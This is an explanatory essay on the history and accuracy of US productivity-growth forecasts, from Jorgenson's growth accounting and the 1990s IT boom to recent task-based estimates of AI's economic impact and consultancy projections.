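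The Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson spent decades refining this method. In *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?* (December 2004), Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh applied it to the American private economy, treating information technology (IT) separately.

| Source of growth in output per hour (points a year) | 1973–95 | 1995–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| More of other capital per hour | 0.49 | 0.83 |
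| Labour quality | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| TFP in making IT | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| TFP everywhere else | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Total | 1.49 | 3.06 |

The two IT rows for the later period add up to 1.45 percentage points, nearly half of all growth, though IT goods made up only about 5 percent of output.

Every row describes the past, and a forecaster needs the same numbers for the next ten years. Jorgenson and his co-authors simplified the problem by assuming that buildings and equipment would grow as fast as output, as they roughly do over long periods. A later version of the method, in a chapter of Lindsey's *Understanding the Growth Slowdown* (2015), gives the resulting formula:

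$$g_y=\frac{v_K\,g_{Q}-v_K(1-\mu)\,g_H+v_L\,g_q+g_A}{1-v_K\,\mu}$$

Here $g_H$ is the growth of hours worked, $\mu$ is the share of capital that isn't land, and $g_Q$ is the growth of capital quality, which rises when firms shift toward short-lived, productive equipment such as computers.

For 2004 to 2014, the 2004 article set $v_K$ at 0.425 and $\mu$ at 0.815, so the denominator is 0.654. Its population data gave growth of 0.72 percent a year in hours and 0.09 percent in labour quality. In the formula, hours subtract 0.06 points and labour quality adds 0.05, so these two demographic terms almost cancel. To reach the article's forecast of 2.6 percent, capital quality and TFP must together contribute 1.70 points, since 1.70 divided by 0.654 is 2.6. Practically the whole forecast therefore comes from two terms that the article described as hard to project. An error of 0.1 points in TFP growth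 changes the forecast by 0.15 points.

They set the values of those terms using averages from past periods. The base case used 1990 to 2003, the optimistic case used 1995 to 2003, and the pessimistic case used 1973 to 1995. A growth accounting forecast made this way extrapolates past trends, with the advantage that readers can see which ones.

Forecasts can be wrong even about the components of growth that are easier to predict. Labour quality was expected to add almost nothing after 2004, but David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found, in a study reproduced in Lindsey's volume, that changes in the workforce added 0.34 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2004 to 2012, more than during the boom. One reason is that less-educated workers lost more of their hours in the recession, which raised the average skill of those still working.

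### Doubts before the boom

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had been buying computers for years, yet output per hour was still growing at about half its pre-1973 rate. Economists came to call this puzzle the productivity paradox or the Solow paradox.

In growth accounting, an input's contribution to output growth equals its growth rate times its share of income. Equipment that earns 1 percent of income therefore adds only 0.2 percentage points a year even if its quantity grows 20 percent. Computers were still a very small part of the capital stock in the 1980s and early 1990s, so this method implied that they could add little to growth. Martin Baily and Robert Gordon also found in 1988 that mismeasured productivity gains explained little of the slowdown.

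The paradox made pessimism look reasonable. In 1993, Paul Krugman wrote that he worried productivity growth might fall further. Four years later, in *How Fast Can the U.S. Economy Grow?* (Harvard Business Review, 1997), he attacked business leaders who thought digital technology and global competition had removed the old limits on growth. He argued that once an economy has put its idle workers and factories to use, output can grow only as fast as the workforce plus output per worker. Each was growing about 1 percent a year, so the limit was about 2 percent. He warned that if the Federal Reserve tried to force faster growth with low interest rates, it would cause inflation. *Stay on Their Backs*, another Krugman article aimed at the same people, put the limit at about 2.5 percent.

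Krugman's opponents often replied that official statistics understated productivity growth. His answer was logically correct. If true productivity growth is 1.5 percentage points higher than the statistics show, true GDP growth is also 1.5 points higher, so the economy is already getting the extra growth and has no additional room to grow faster.

The argument holds only if the error is the same in every year and the employment figures are right. When Krugman's article appeared, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that productivity had grown 0.8 percent in 1996. Within about a year, it lowered its estimate of 1996 growth in hours by 0.6 percentage points and raised its estimate of output, which brought productivity growth to 1.9 percent. By 2007 the figure for 1996 was 2.7 percent. The boom had started before Krugman wrote, but the data he used did not show it.

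Critics of the speed limit who wrote in The American Prospect accepted its arithmetic but questioned its assumptions about the two growth rates. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had speculated in 1996 that computing might raise productivity before the century ended. The critics and Greenspan were right. GDP grew by more than 4 percent in each year from 1997 to 2000, unemployment fell to about 4 percent, and inflation rose only modestly.

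Gordon remained sceptical for longer. In papers around 2000 he argued that, apart from an ordinary cyclical upswing, productivity growth had risen only among makers of computers and other durable goods. He had a good case for the early years, but by 2003 TFP growth outside IT production was 0.5 percentage points a year higher than before 1995, as the table shows. Retailers and wholesalers were among the businesses that had reorganised around the new systems.

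### The boom becomes the forecast

By the turn of the century most economists had accepted that computers mattered for productivity. *Raising the Speed Limit*, a working paper titled in reply to Krugman, attributed the acceleration in productivity to information technology. Forecasters then had to decide how much of the acceleration to include in their projections.

Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2002) projected productivity growth of 2.21 percent a year for the following decade, with a range of 1.33 to 2.92. In the same year Oliner and Sichel, then at the Federal Reserve, gave a range of about 2 to 2.75 percent, which implied that much, and perhaps all, of the boom's extra growth would last. After two more strong years, Jorgenson and his colleagues raised their projection to 2.6 percent in December 2004. *The Sources of the Second Surge of U.S. Productivity* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh 2006) gave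 the same figure in March 2006. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh 2007) lowered it to 2.5 percent in February 2007 and found "little evidence" that the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s would return, although growth had already been slow again for about two years.

The table compares these forecasts with actual growth in output per hour outside farming. The growth figures are approximate because they combine averages for the periods before and after 2004.

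| Date | Forecaster | Forecast for the next decade (% a year) | Outcome | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | 1.2 | 2.8 | −1.6 |
| 1997 | Krugman, for "the next few years" | 1.0 | 3.1 | −2.1 |
| 2001 | CBO | 2.7 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
| 2002 | Jorgenson and colleagues | 2.2 | 1.9 | +0.3 |
| 2002 | Oliner and Sichel | 2.0 to 2.75 | 1.9 | +0.1 to +0.9 |
| 2004 | Jorgenson and colleagues | 2.6 | 1.4 | +1.2 |
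| 2007 | Jorgenson and colleagues | 2.5 | 1.4 | +1.1 |
| 2007 | CBO | 2.3 | 1.4 | +0.9 |
| 2007 | Median professional forecaster | 2.2 | 1.4 | +0.8 |
| 2007 | Gordon | 2.0 | 1.4 | +0.6 |

Jorgenson's team made a more accurate forecast in 2002, with data on five years of the boom, than in 2004, with data on eight. In 2004, the year the boom ended, they raised a forecast that had been nearly right because of the additional years of fast growth. CBO's 2001 projection looks accurate partly by luck, since three or four more years of fast growth made up for the slow ones that followed.

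A no-change forecast, which assumes that productivity would keep growing at its average rate since 1947, would have been more accurate than the projections by CBO in 1997 and Jorgenson's team in 2004, and about as accurate as CBO's in 2007.

The forecasts of total GDP were less accurate. In *Potential Growth of the U.S. Economy*, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2006) projected growth of about 3 percent a year, with a pessimistic case of 1.9 percent. Actual growth over the next ten years was about 1.5 percent. The deep recession of 2007 to 2009, which no growth accounting exercise could have foreseen, accounts for part of the shortfall, but the productivity slowdown began before the recession.

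What had ended? Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's decomposition, which uses a slightly different measure from Jorgenson's, gives the size of each swing.

| Source (points a year) | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and using IT | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| TFP outside the IT industries | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Everything else | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

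About half of the rise, and more than half of the fall, came from TFP outside the IT industries. Oliner suggests that the internet made ordinary businesses much more efficient, and that firms may have adopted its most productive uses first. John Fernald, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, likewise thinks many of the gains from reorganising around computers could happen only once. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, describes the boom as a one-time jump in the level of productivity, with output per hour rising 14 percent above its earlier trend over about eight years before returning to its old growth rate. The forecasters of 2004 had projected the faster growth as if it were permanent.

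### How long forecasters took to notice

After productivity growth slowed in 1973, many economists blamed the oil shock and the recession and expected a recovery. The President's Council of Economic Advisers did not cut its estimate of the economy's potential growth until 1977, and cut it again in 1979. Economists were still debating the causes of the slowdown in a journal symposium in 1988.

The lag in forecasts after 1995 is easier to date, because the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys professional forecasters about productivity growth over the next ten years. Their median forecast was 1.5 percent in 1992 and stayed at or below that level through 1998, three years into the boom. It jumped in 2000 and reached 2.5 percent in 2001. CBO raised its projection from 1.2 percent in January 1997 to 2.7 percent in January 2001.

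Both groups were then slow to recognize that the boom had ended. The survey median was still high in 2006, and CBO's projection stayed near 2.25 percent until 2008, four years after productivity growth slowed. By 2014 CBO had cut its estimate of potential GDP in 2017 by 7.4 percent. Baily and Barry Bosworth show in Lindsey's volume that CBO attributed only 1.8 points of that cut to the recession and weak recovery, and 4.8 points to reassessing trends that had begun before the recession.

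Data revisions explain part of the delay. The first ten published estimates of 1996 productivity growth had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points, and Jorgenson and colleagues found that a spread of that size was typical of other years. Definitions also changed. In 1999 the government's accountants began counting software as investment, which raised measured output and IT capital for past years as well. Revisions in the mid-2000s were mostly downward, so the boom's last years looked better at the time than they do now.

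Even with perfect data, economists would have taken a long time to recognise the 1990s speed-up in productivity growth. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a fast-growth period. When the model is run on today's revised figures only up to the end of 1997, more than two years after growth had changed, the probability is rising but still short of certainty. With data through the end of 2025, the probability of a new fast-growth period is 57 percent using labour productivity and 21 percent using TFP, so it is not yet clear whether the recent improvement will last.

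Forecasters have good reason to revise their projections slowly, because yearly productivity growth often moves by a percentage point or more and then returns to trend. A forecaster who raised a ten-year projection after each good year would usually be wrong. But this delay means that ten-year projections mostly reflect growth over the previous decade and are least accurate shortly after growth has changed.

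### Forecasts from one conference

In December 2014 the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, brought together economists with very different reputations, and Lindsey's volume collects their papers. They had the same data and made their forecasts at nearly the same time, so the differences between their forecasts come from their methods and judgement.

From 2014 to 2024, output per hour in nonfarm business grew by about 1.7 percent a year, according to BLS data, slowly at first and faster from 2020. GDP grew by about 2.5 percent a year.

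| Forecaster | Expected (% a year) | Delivered | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels | GDP 1.75, range 1.56 to 2.20 (2012–22) | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Fernald, Juneau and Wang | Output per hour just under 1.9 | 1.7 | +0.2 |
| Fernald, Juneau and Wang | GDP 2.1 | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| Oliner | Output per hour 1.8, or nearly 2.5 if IT revived | 1.7 | +0.1 |
| Gordon | Output per hour 1.6 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
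| Gordon | GDP per person 0.9 (2007–32) | 1.2 (to 2024) | −0.3 so far |
| Brynjolfsson and McAfee | No number | | Can't be scored |

Projections of growth in output per hour from Gordon, Fernald, CBO and others ranged from 1.6 to about 2 percent. Oliner noted at the time that Gordon, famous for his pessimism, was close to the other forecasters. Every numerical forecast was within about 0.2 points of actual growth. The errors for Fernald and Gordon are approximate, because Fernald's forecast had no fixed end date and Gordon's 1.6 is Oliner's conversion of a figure for the whole economy.

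Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT, were the optimists among the contributors. In their chapter, taken from their book *The Second Machine Age*, they called the slow growth since 2005 a lull like the one that followed the introduction of electric power, and expected "bounty that vastly exceeds anything we've ever seen before". They gave no rate or date, so their view is consistent with the faster growth of the 2020s but would also have been consistent with another decade of slow growth.

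The economists who gave numerical forecasts did well mainly because the trend in productivity growth did not change in the first half of the decade. Assuming that the 2004 to 2012 rate of 1.56 percent would continue would have been about as accurate as any of their forecasts, while the average since 1889, about 2.25 percent, would have been roughly half a point too high. The long-run average was the better predictor when the trend changed in 1995 and 2004. Nobody has found a way to tell in advance whether the trend will change in a given decade.

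The statistical ranges in the volume are wide for this reason. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson put a 90 percent chance on productivity growth of between 0.6 and 3.4 percent over the following ten years. A model by James Kahn and Robert Rich gave a 75 percent range of slightly below zero to about 4 percent for growth five years ahead. Oliner remarks that a range like that has almost no predictive power, but it was an honest statement of the uncertainty and more useful to someone planning a pension fund than a point forecast to two decimal places.

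Jorgenson's GDP forecast had the largest error, and actual growth exceeded even his optimistic case. One reason is that he forecast potential GDP, while the economy began the period with high unemployment and so had room to catch up. The other is that his team underestimated gains in education. They assumed that young men would be no more likely to earn a degree in 2022 than in 2012, and expected growth in labour quality to fall from 0.46 to 0.09 percent a year. The share of American adults with a bachelor's degree instead rose from about 31 to 38 percent over those years. His team had used the same 0.09 percent estimate in 2004, and it was too low then as well.

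### Gordon's case for slow growth

Gordon published the full version of his argument in 2016 as *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. He argues that growth in the century after 1870 was exceptional because a cluster of inventions changed nearly every part of life, and each change could happen only once. After a household gets running water, for example, a better tap adds little. Most American homes had no utility connections in 1870, but by 1940 most urban homes had electricity, gas, a telephone, running water and sewer connections. Over the same period, streetcars and then cars replaced horses, and infant mortality fell sharply.

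Gordon bases his argument on total factor productivity, which he estimates grew almost three times as fast from 1920 to 1970 as it has since. Computers brought a second, much shorter period of faster growth, from the mid-1990s to 2004. It was shorter because computers mostly changed entertainment, communication and information, and left food, housing, transport and health care much as they were. Gordon lists what computers had already done since 1972, including ending the routine retyping of documents and introducing bar codes, cash machines and e-commerce, and doubts that AI or driverless cars will do more.

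He did not forecast that innovation would slow down. He assumed that it would continue at its average pace since 1972 and then subtracted what he called headwinds. His 2014 version, in Lindsey's volume, works like this:

| Step | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Growth of GDP per person, 1891–2007 | 2.0 |
| Slower productivity growth since 1972 | −0.6 |
| Ageing population and stalled education | −0.5 |
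| GDP per person, 2007–32 | 0.9 |
| Rising inequality and government debt | −0.7 |
| Disposable income of the bottom 99 percent | 0.2 |

The first two headwinds slow the growth of output. Hours of work per person fall as the baby-boom generation retires, and the long rise in high-school completion ended around 1970. The other two are a growing share of income for the top 1 percent and higher taxes to pay for the debt, which would make everyone else's income grow more slowly than GDP. The 2016 book moves the start of the forecast to 2015 and runs it to 2040. It projects annual growth of 1.2 percent in output per hour for the whole economy, 0.8 percent in GDP per person and 0.3 percent in the median person's disposable income.

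The book's forecast of GDP per person already looks too low. Growth of 0.8 percent a year for 25 years adds up to 22 percent, but GDP per person rose by about 19 percent between 2014 and 2024 alone, so it would have to nearly stop growing until 2040 to match Gordon's figure. Gordon had complained that critics argued with him only about technology and ignored the headwinds, but his forecast of the headwinds has been much less accurate than his productivity forecast. He expected retirement to keep cutting hours of work per person, but they rose slightly as unemployment fell and many younger people returned to work. He has been more accurate on debt, since federal debt has grown from about 75 percent of GDP in 2014 to roughly 100 percent.

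One objection to Gordon's reading of history, which Kurzweil also makes, is that GDP misses free digital services. Gordon replies that GDP has always missed a great deal. For example, Henry Ford cut the price of the Model T from $900 in 1910 to $265 in 1923, but the consumer price index did not include cars until 1935. The undercount can explain the slowdown only if it is getting worse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) reviews four studies that used different methods, and none found that mismeasurement was the main cause.

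The other objection comes from Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago, who compared productivity in the computer era with productivity in the age of electrification. Both eras began with a long period of slow growth followed by an acceleration, and in the electric era a second slowdown gave way to the fastest growth on record. Gordon replies that much of the surge after 1932 came from recovery from the Depression and a doubling of output during the war. This is a good reason to be cautious about the comparison, but it doesn't show that a second surge is impossible. If one came, Gordon would have to explain why it arrived after the great inventions had, in his view, run out.

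### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree with Gordon about the data but interpret them differently. Productivity growth stayed low while image and speech recognition improved, and they think this is because general-purpose technologies take time to raise productivity. Firms first spend years developing the new processes, skills and business models that the technology needs.

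American factories took about thirty years to benefit fully from electric motors. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor but kept the old layout, with machines crowded around a central shaft on several floors, and productivity barely changed. A later generation of managers gave every machine its own motor and arranged the floor to follow the flow of materials, and output per worker doubled or tripled. A study of over 600 firms found a similar delay with computers, whose full benefits took five to seven years to appear, and found that each dollar of hardware could require up to nine more in software, training and reorganisation.

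The J-curve adds that official statistics understate productivity while firms redesign their operations and overstate its growth afterward. Suppose an economy produces 100 units with 100 hours of work, and firms then move 5 of those hours to redesigning their operations. Statisticians count 95 units from the same 100 hours, so measured productivity falls 5 percent, because the accounts don't record the redesign as an investment. Later the 5 hours return to ordinary production and the new methods raise output to 110. Measured productivity rises almost 16 percent, from 95 to 110, though the true gain over the whole episode is 10 percent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

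In growth accounting terms, the error in measured TFP growth is roughly

$$g_A^{\text{measured}}-g_A^{\text{true}}\approx s_U\,g_U-s_I\,g_I$$

where $g_I$ is the growth of spending on these unrecorded assets and $g_U$ the growth of the stock that firms have built up. The weights $s_I$ and $s_U$ are the spending, and the income the stock earns, relative to output. Early on, spending grows fast from nothing and the stock earns little, so measured TFP growth is too low. Once spending levels off, the stock keeps producing and measured growth is too high. This could also be one reason why the forecasts of 2004 overshot, if some of the boom they extended came from harvesting old investments.

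The theory can be tested on past data because economists can infer unrecorded assets from the stock market. Investors value a firm with well-designed processes at more than its buildings and equipment. In a companion paper on the J-curve, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used this to adjust official TFP for investments that went along with computers and software. Their adjusted level was 11.3 percent above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year after 2004, while annual TFP growth slowed by about 1.3 points. By their measure, most of the slowdown was real and hidden investment in computing explains perhaps a quarter of it, though it could explain more if the official figures overstated growth during the boom.

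The theory is much harder to test when applied to the future, because it is consistent with both slow productivity growth, while firms are still investing, and fast growth, once they are collecting the returns. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020), in *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*, concede that the hope that some early-stage ideas will eventually transform productivity is difficult to falsify until the next few decades have passed. They also say they don't know for sure when, or if, faster growth is coming. The historical delays don't narrow the date much. Counting from 2017, when they first applied the argument to AI, a delay of five to seven years, as in the computer study, would have ended by 2024, but a delay of thirty years, as with electrification, would last until 2047.

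The J-curve theory treats slow growth as the bottom of a J only if firms are spending heavily on reorganisation and training, so a decade in which productivity stayed flat and that spending didn't rise would contradict it. Researchers can check this every year using surveys of firms and market valuations. Brynjolfsson has also accepted a deadline by betting Gordon on productivity growth in the 2020s.

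## Estimates that add up the tasks AI can do

Growth accounting splits the growth of the whole economy into parts, whereas most low and mid-range AI forecasts build up from individual tasks. The forecaster estimates which tasks AI can help with and how much it saves on each, then multiplies the savings by those tasks' share of the economy. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), economists at the OECD, find that most predictions of extra labour productivity growth range from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point a year, depending on the model and the inputs.

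The multiplication rests on a theorem that the American economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose firms spend 5 percent of GDP on answering customers' questions, and a new tool cuts that cost by a fifth. The tool frees resources worth 1 percent of GDP, so TFP rises by about 1 percent. With many tasks, the gains add up:

$$\Delta \ln \mathrm{TFP}\approx\sum_i s_i\,c_i$$

Here $s_i$ is spending on task $i$ as a share of GDP, and $c_i$ is the proportional fall in its cost. A forecaster doesn't need to know how the tasks fit together or where the freed workers go. In a competitive economy, an extra worker is worth about the same wherever firms employ one, so a task's spending share measures how much it matters.

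The theorem assumes that prices reflect costs, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that the freed workers find other work. It also requires cost changes to be small, because large ones alter the spending shares that the formula holds fixed. This last condition matters little for moderate gains, since the simple product came close to the exact result even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

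### One formula, three sets of inputs

Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in 2024, using four inputs:

$$\text{TFP gain}=E\times P\times C\times L$$

$E$ is the share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect, $P$ is the share of those tasks where using AI is profitable, $C$ is the average saving in labour costs, and $L$ is labour's share of the cost of such tasks. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his inputs with those of Aghion and Bunel (2024), *AI and Growth*, who used the same formula. The last column adds a later estimate from Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*.

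| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio of the two | Merali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 19.9% |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 100% |
| Average gain per task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 175% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | 19.9% |
| Gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 | 1.8 |

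Differences in exposure to AI account for nearly half of the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, using logarithms so that the contributions add up. The share of tasks where using AI is profitable accounts for about a third, and the cost saving per task for a sixth.

Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from a study that counted a task as exposed if a language model could substantially cut the time it takes. Aghion and Bunel used a study that based exposure on the abilities jobs require, which produces a much higher share. That study measured the share of tasks rather than of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assumed the two were similar.

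For the second input, Acemoglu used a finding that replacing people with computer vision would save money in only 23 percent of exposed tasks at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel objected that this assumes costs won't fall for a decade. The same study implies that the share would reach about 50 percent after ten years if computing costs fell 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they halved every year.

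The saving per task comes from a handful of experiments. Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average of a 14 percent gain for customer service workers and a 40 percent gain on writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel added a study in which programmers gained 56 percent, and used a later, higher figure for customer service. They calculated a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by using the lowest and highest value of every input.

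The share of tasks exposed to AI also limits how large the estimate can be. If AI did all of Acemoglu's exposed tasks for free, the saving would be 20 percent times 53.5 percent, or about 11 percent of all costs. Spread over ten years, that is about one point of growth a year, so better AI cannot produce explosive growth in this formula unless the list of exposed tasks gets longer.

### How the estimate reaches 20 percent

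Merali's estimate comes from an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some worked alone, and others had access to one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and expert graders marked the results. Base earnings per minute, which mostly reflect speed, rose 81 percent with AI. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by another 8 percent.

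Extending that trend to the middle of the decade gives $1.813/0.92^5=2.75$, or output 175 percent above that of an unaided worker. Merali multiplied this gain by Acemoglu's exposure figure and by labour's share, and assumed that AI would be profitable in every exposed task because running it costs far less than a professional's wage.

The 175 percent is a productivity gain, while $C$ was meant to be a cost saving, and a cost can't fall by more than 100 percent. Acemoglu also put a productivity gain in that slot, but at 27 percent the difference is small. At 175 percent the true cost saving is 64 percent, and the answer depends on how people respond to the lower price. If $s$ is the share of costs that AI affects, $p$ the productivity gain and $\sigma$ the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the exact gain under the usual assumptions is

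$$\left(1-s+s(1+p)^{\sigma-1}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}-1$$

With Merali's inputs, $s$ is 0.113, and the gain is 19.9 percent only if $\sigma$ equals 2, meaning that buyers shift their spending heavily toward what AI makes cheaper. If spending shares stay constant ($\sigma=1$), the gain is 12 percent. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, the gain is just under 10 percent. With Acemoglu's inputs, lowering $\sigma$ from 2 to 0.5 reduces the gain only from 0.66 to 0.56 percent.

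Merali's use of the fifth year as an average lowers the estimate, because TFP at the end of a decade depends on how good AI is by then. On the same trend, the gain per task in the tenth year would be about 317 percent, and with $\sigma$ at 0.5 the total would be close to 13 percent.

This experiment therefore suggests a TFP gain of perhaps 10 to 13 percent over ten years if firms use AI on every exposed task, and roughly half that if they use it on half of them. The underlying trend is also only just statistically significant, and ten years is a long time to extrapolate it.

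### Inputs that have aged

Acemoglu's 27 percent and Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent are based on papers published in 2023, so the AI tools studied date from early 2023 or before. The exposure ratings they used also date from 2023, and the computer vision study covered a different kind of AI. Merali's experiment included models up to 2025, but participants had a plain chatbot that couldn't operate other software. Their gains on tasks that required several steps with other tools were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

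AI systems in late 2026 do much more of this work themselves. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, describes how programmers now hand debugging and testing to an agent that changes the files itself, whereas earlier tools suggested single lines of code.

The price assumption became outdated even faster. In September 2026, Epoch AI's "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 92 percent. Aghion and Bunel's central case had computing costs falling 22 percent a year. The two rates measure different things, and the cost of adopting AI also includes staff time and new software, but 23 percent now looks much too low for the share of tasks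 where using AI will be profitable by 2034.

A rough update keeps Acemoglu's exposure and labour share, raises the share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable to 80 percent, and uses the cost saving that Merali measured (an 81 percent gain in speed saves 45 percent of the time). The ten-year gain becomes 3.8 percent, nearly six times the original. With Aghion and Bunel's exposure of 60 percent, it becomes 11.5 percent, or about 1.1 points a year. These results fall in the middle or upper part of the published range, far below the explosive forecasts.

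However, some inputs are probably too high. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Bloom, 2026) notes that experiments tend to study jobs where large gains already seemed plausible. Applying the average saving from these experiments to every exposed task overstates the total. Trials lasting half an hour also leave out the meetings, checking and waiting that fill much of a working week.

Data on actual AI use provide a partial check on Acemoglu's estimate. Korinek and colleagues' starting point for mid-2026 has about 1.4 percent of work done with AI and a log productivity gain of 0.30 to 0.45 on that work. The formula then gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent since 2024, around half of what Acemoglu expected for a decade, in about a quarter of the time. This gain is estimated from usage data and assumed savings, not measured in national productivity, but if it is even roughly right, Acemoglu's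 total will probably prove too low.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula counts only how much cheaper a task gets when AI takes it over. Jones and Tonetti find that this one-time saving can be the less important part of the gain. A firm that switches from workers to machines as soon as the costs are equal saves nothing on the day it switches. It gains afterwards, because the machines keep improving much faster than people do. The formula leaves out these later gains, which could be large for a technology whose price falls as fast as AI's.

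The estimates also leave out new products and new kinds of work, because a list of existing tasks can't include them. The formula counts AI's improvements to the quality of what people buy only if the experiments happen to measure them.

The omission of research matters most to the optimists. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound because it leaves out the automation of ideas. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* is more sharply critical of Acemoglu, objecting that his paper sets aside the most important channel and still claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy. The essay says that getting scientists to use more computing power could by itself double productivity growth.

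The amount research could add within ten years is much less certain. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios it adds very little by 2030, but their model doesn't let better ideas improve AI. Baily and colleagues see suggestive evidence that generative AI makes research more efficient, as the microscope did, but they give no number. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London has tried to estimate this effect using investment data instead of task lists. In a talk announced by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, he put AI's contribution to labour productivity growth at up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

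Other omissions make the estimates too high. The formula leaves out the cost of retraining staff, rebuilding software and redesigning a firm's processes, and it assumes that savings reach the rest of the economy through lower prices. Aghion and Bunel worry that a few large companies control the data and computing power and could keep new competitors out. Baily and colleagues found that regulation, skill shortages and adoption costs were slowing firms down, and that some projects had disappointed.

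Merali found that people using the strongest models earned average grades of about 4.3 out of 7, no better than people using weak models, because they edited good drafts into worse ones. The strongest models averaged above 6 when working alone. Firms could avoid this loss of quality by letting AI do such tasks alone, but they would have to reorganise the work and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

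Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate without a list of tasks, by assuming that AI would repeat an earlier wave of technology. Productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 percentage points higher in the electrification years of 1921 to 1932 than before the First World War, and American productivity growth was 0.8 points higher in the computer boom than in the decade before. This method counts gains from new products and reorganisation, which the formula misses. But it is based on two successful waves, so it largely assumes that AI will succeed too. Aghion and Bunel expect the boost to fade once most firms have adopted AI.

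### The same weakness as in the 1990s

Growth accounting in the mid-1990s also multiplied a share by a rate of change, and its forecasts missed the effect computers had once they became cheaper and more common. The task formula has the same weakness because its shares and savings describe the technology at the time of the studies. Forecasts made this way extend the conditions in their data, so they can also be too high, as they were in 2004, when forecasters extended a boom that was ending. The 2024 estimates use data from the first years of a fast-improving technology, a period that resembles 1995 more than 2004, so they are more likely to be too low than too high.

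### Consultancy and bank forecasts near their dates

Consultancies published forecasts of AI-driven growth years before ChatGPT, and their estimates were far higher than Acemoglu's. Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016) covered 12 developed economies. The study behind it, Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, projected that US growth would reach 4.6 percent a year by 2035 with AI, compared with 2.6 percent without it.

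Most of that gain comes from Purdy and Daugherty's decision to treat AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital. With that assumption, US output in 2035 is $8.3 trillion, or 35 percent, above a baseline of $23.8 trillion. If AI instead raises TFP as earlier technologies did, the gain is $0.9 trillion.

PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains a forecast the firm first published in 2017. PwC projected that world GDP would rise from $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030 without further AI, and that AI could add up to 14 percent, or $15.7 trillion, to the 2030 figure. More than half of that gain comes from consumers wanting better and more personalised products, an effect PwC estimated partly from its own experts' scores. The sensitivity tests were mild, and a ten-year delay in reaching the same level of adoption still leaves a gain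 of 9.8 percent in 2030.

In 2018 McKinsey estimated that AI could add about 1.2 percentage points a year to world growth through 2030. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add 1.5 points a year to US productivity growth, with no fixed start date. The table's last column assumes that AI has added nothing so far and that the rest of the economy follows the forecaster's baseline, or 3 percent a year for McKinsey's estimate.

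| Forecast | Claim | Average extra growth (points a year) | Growth needed from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, 2016 | US output 35% higher in 2035 | 1.6 | About 6% a year |
| PwC, 2017 | World output up to 14% higher in 2030 | 0.9 | About 6.5% a year |
| McKinsey, 2018 | World output about 16% higher in 2030 | 1.2 | About 7% a year |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US productivity growth higher for ten years | 1.5 | Can't be calculated without a start date |

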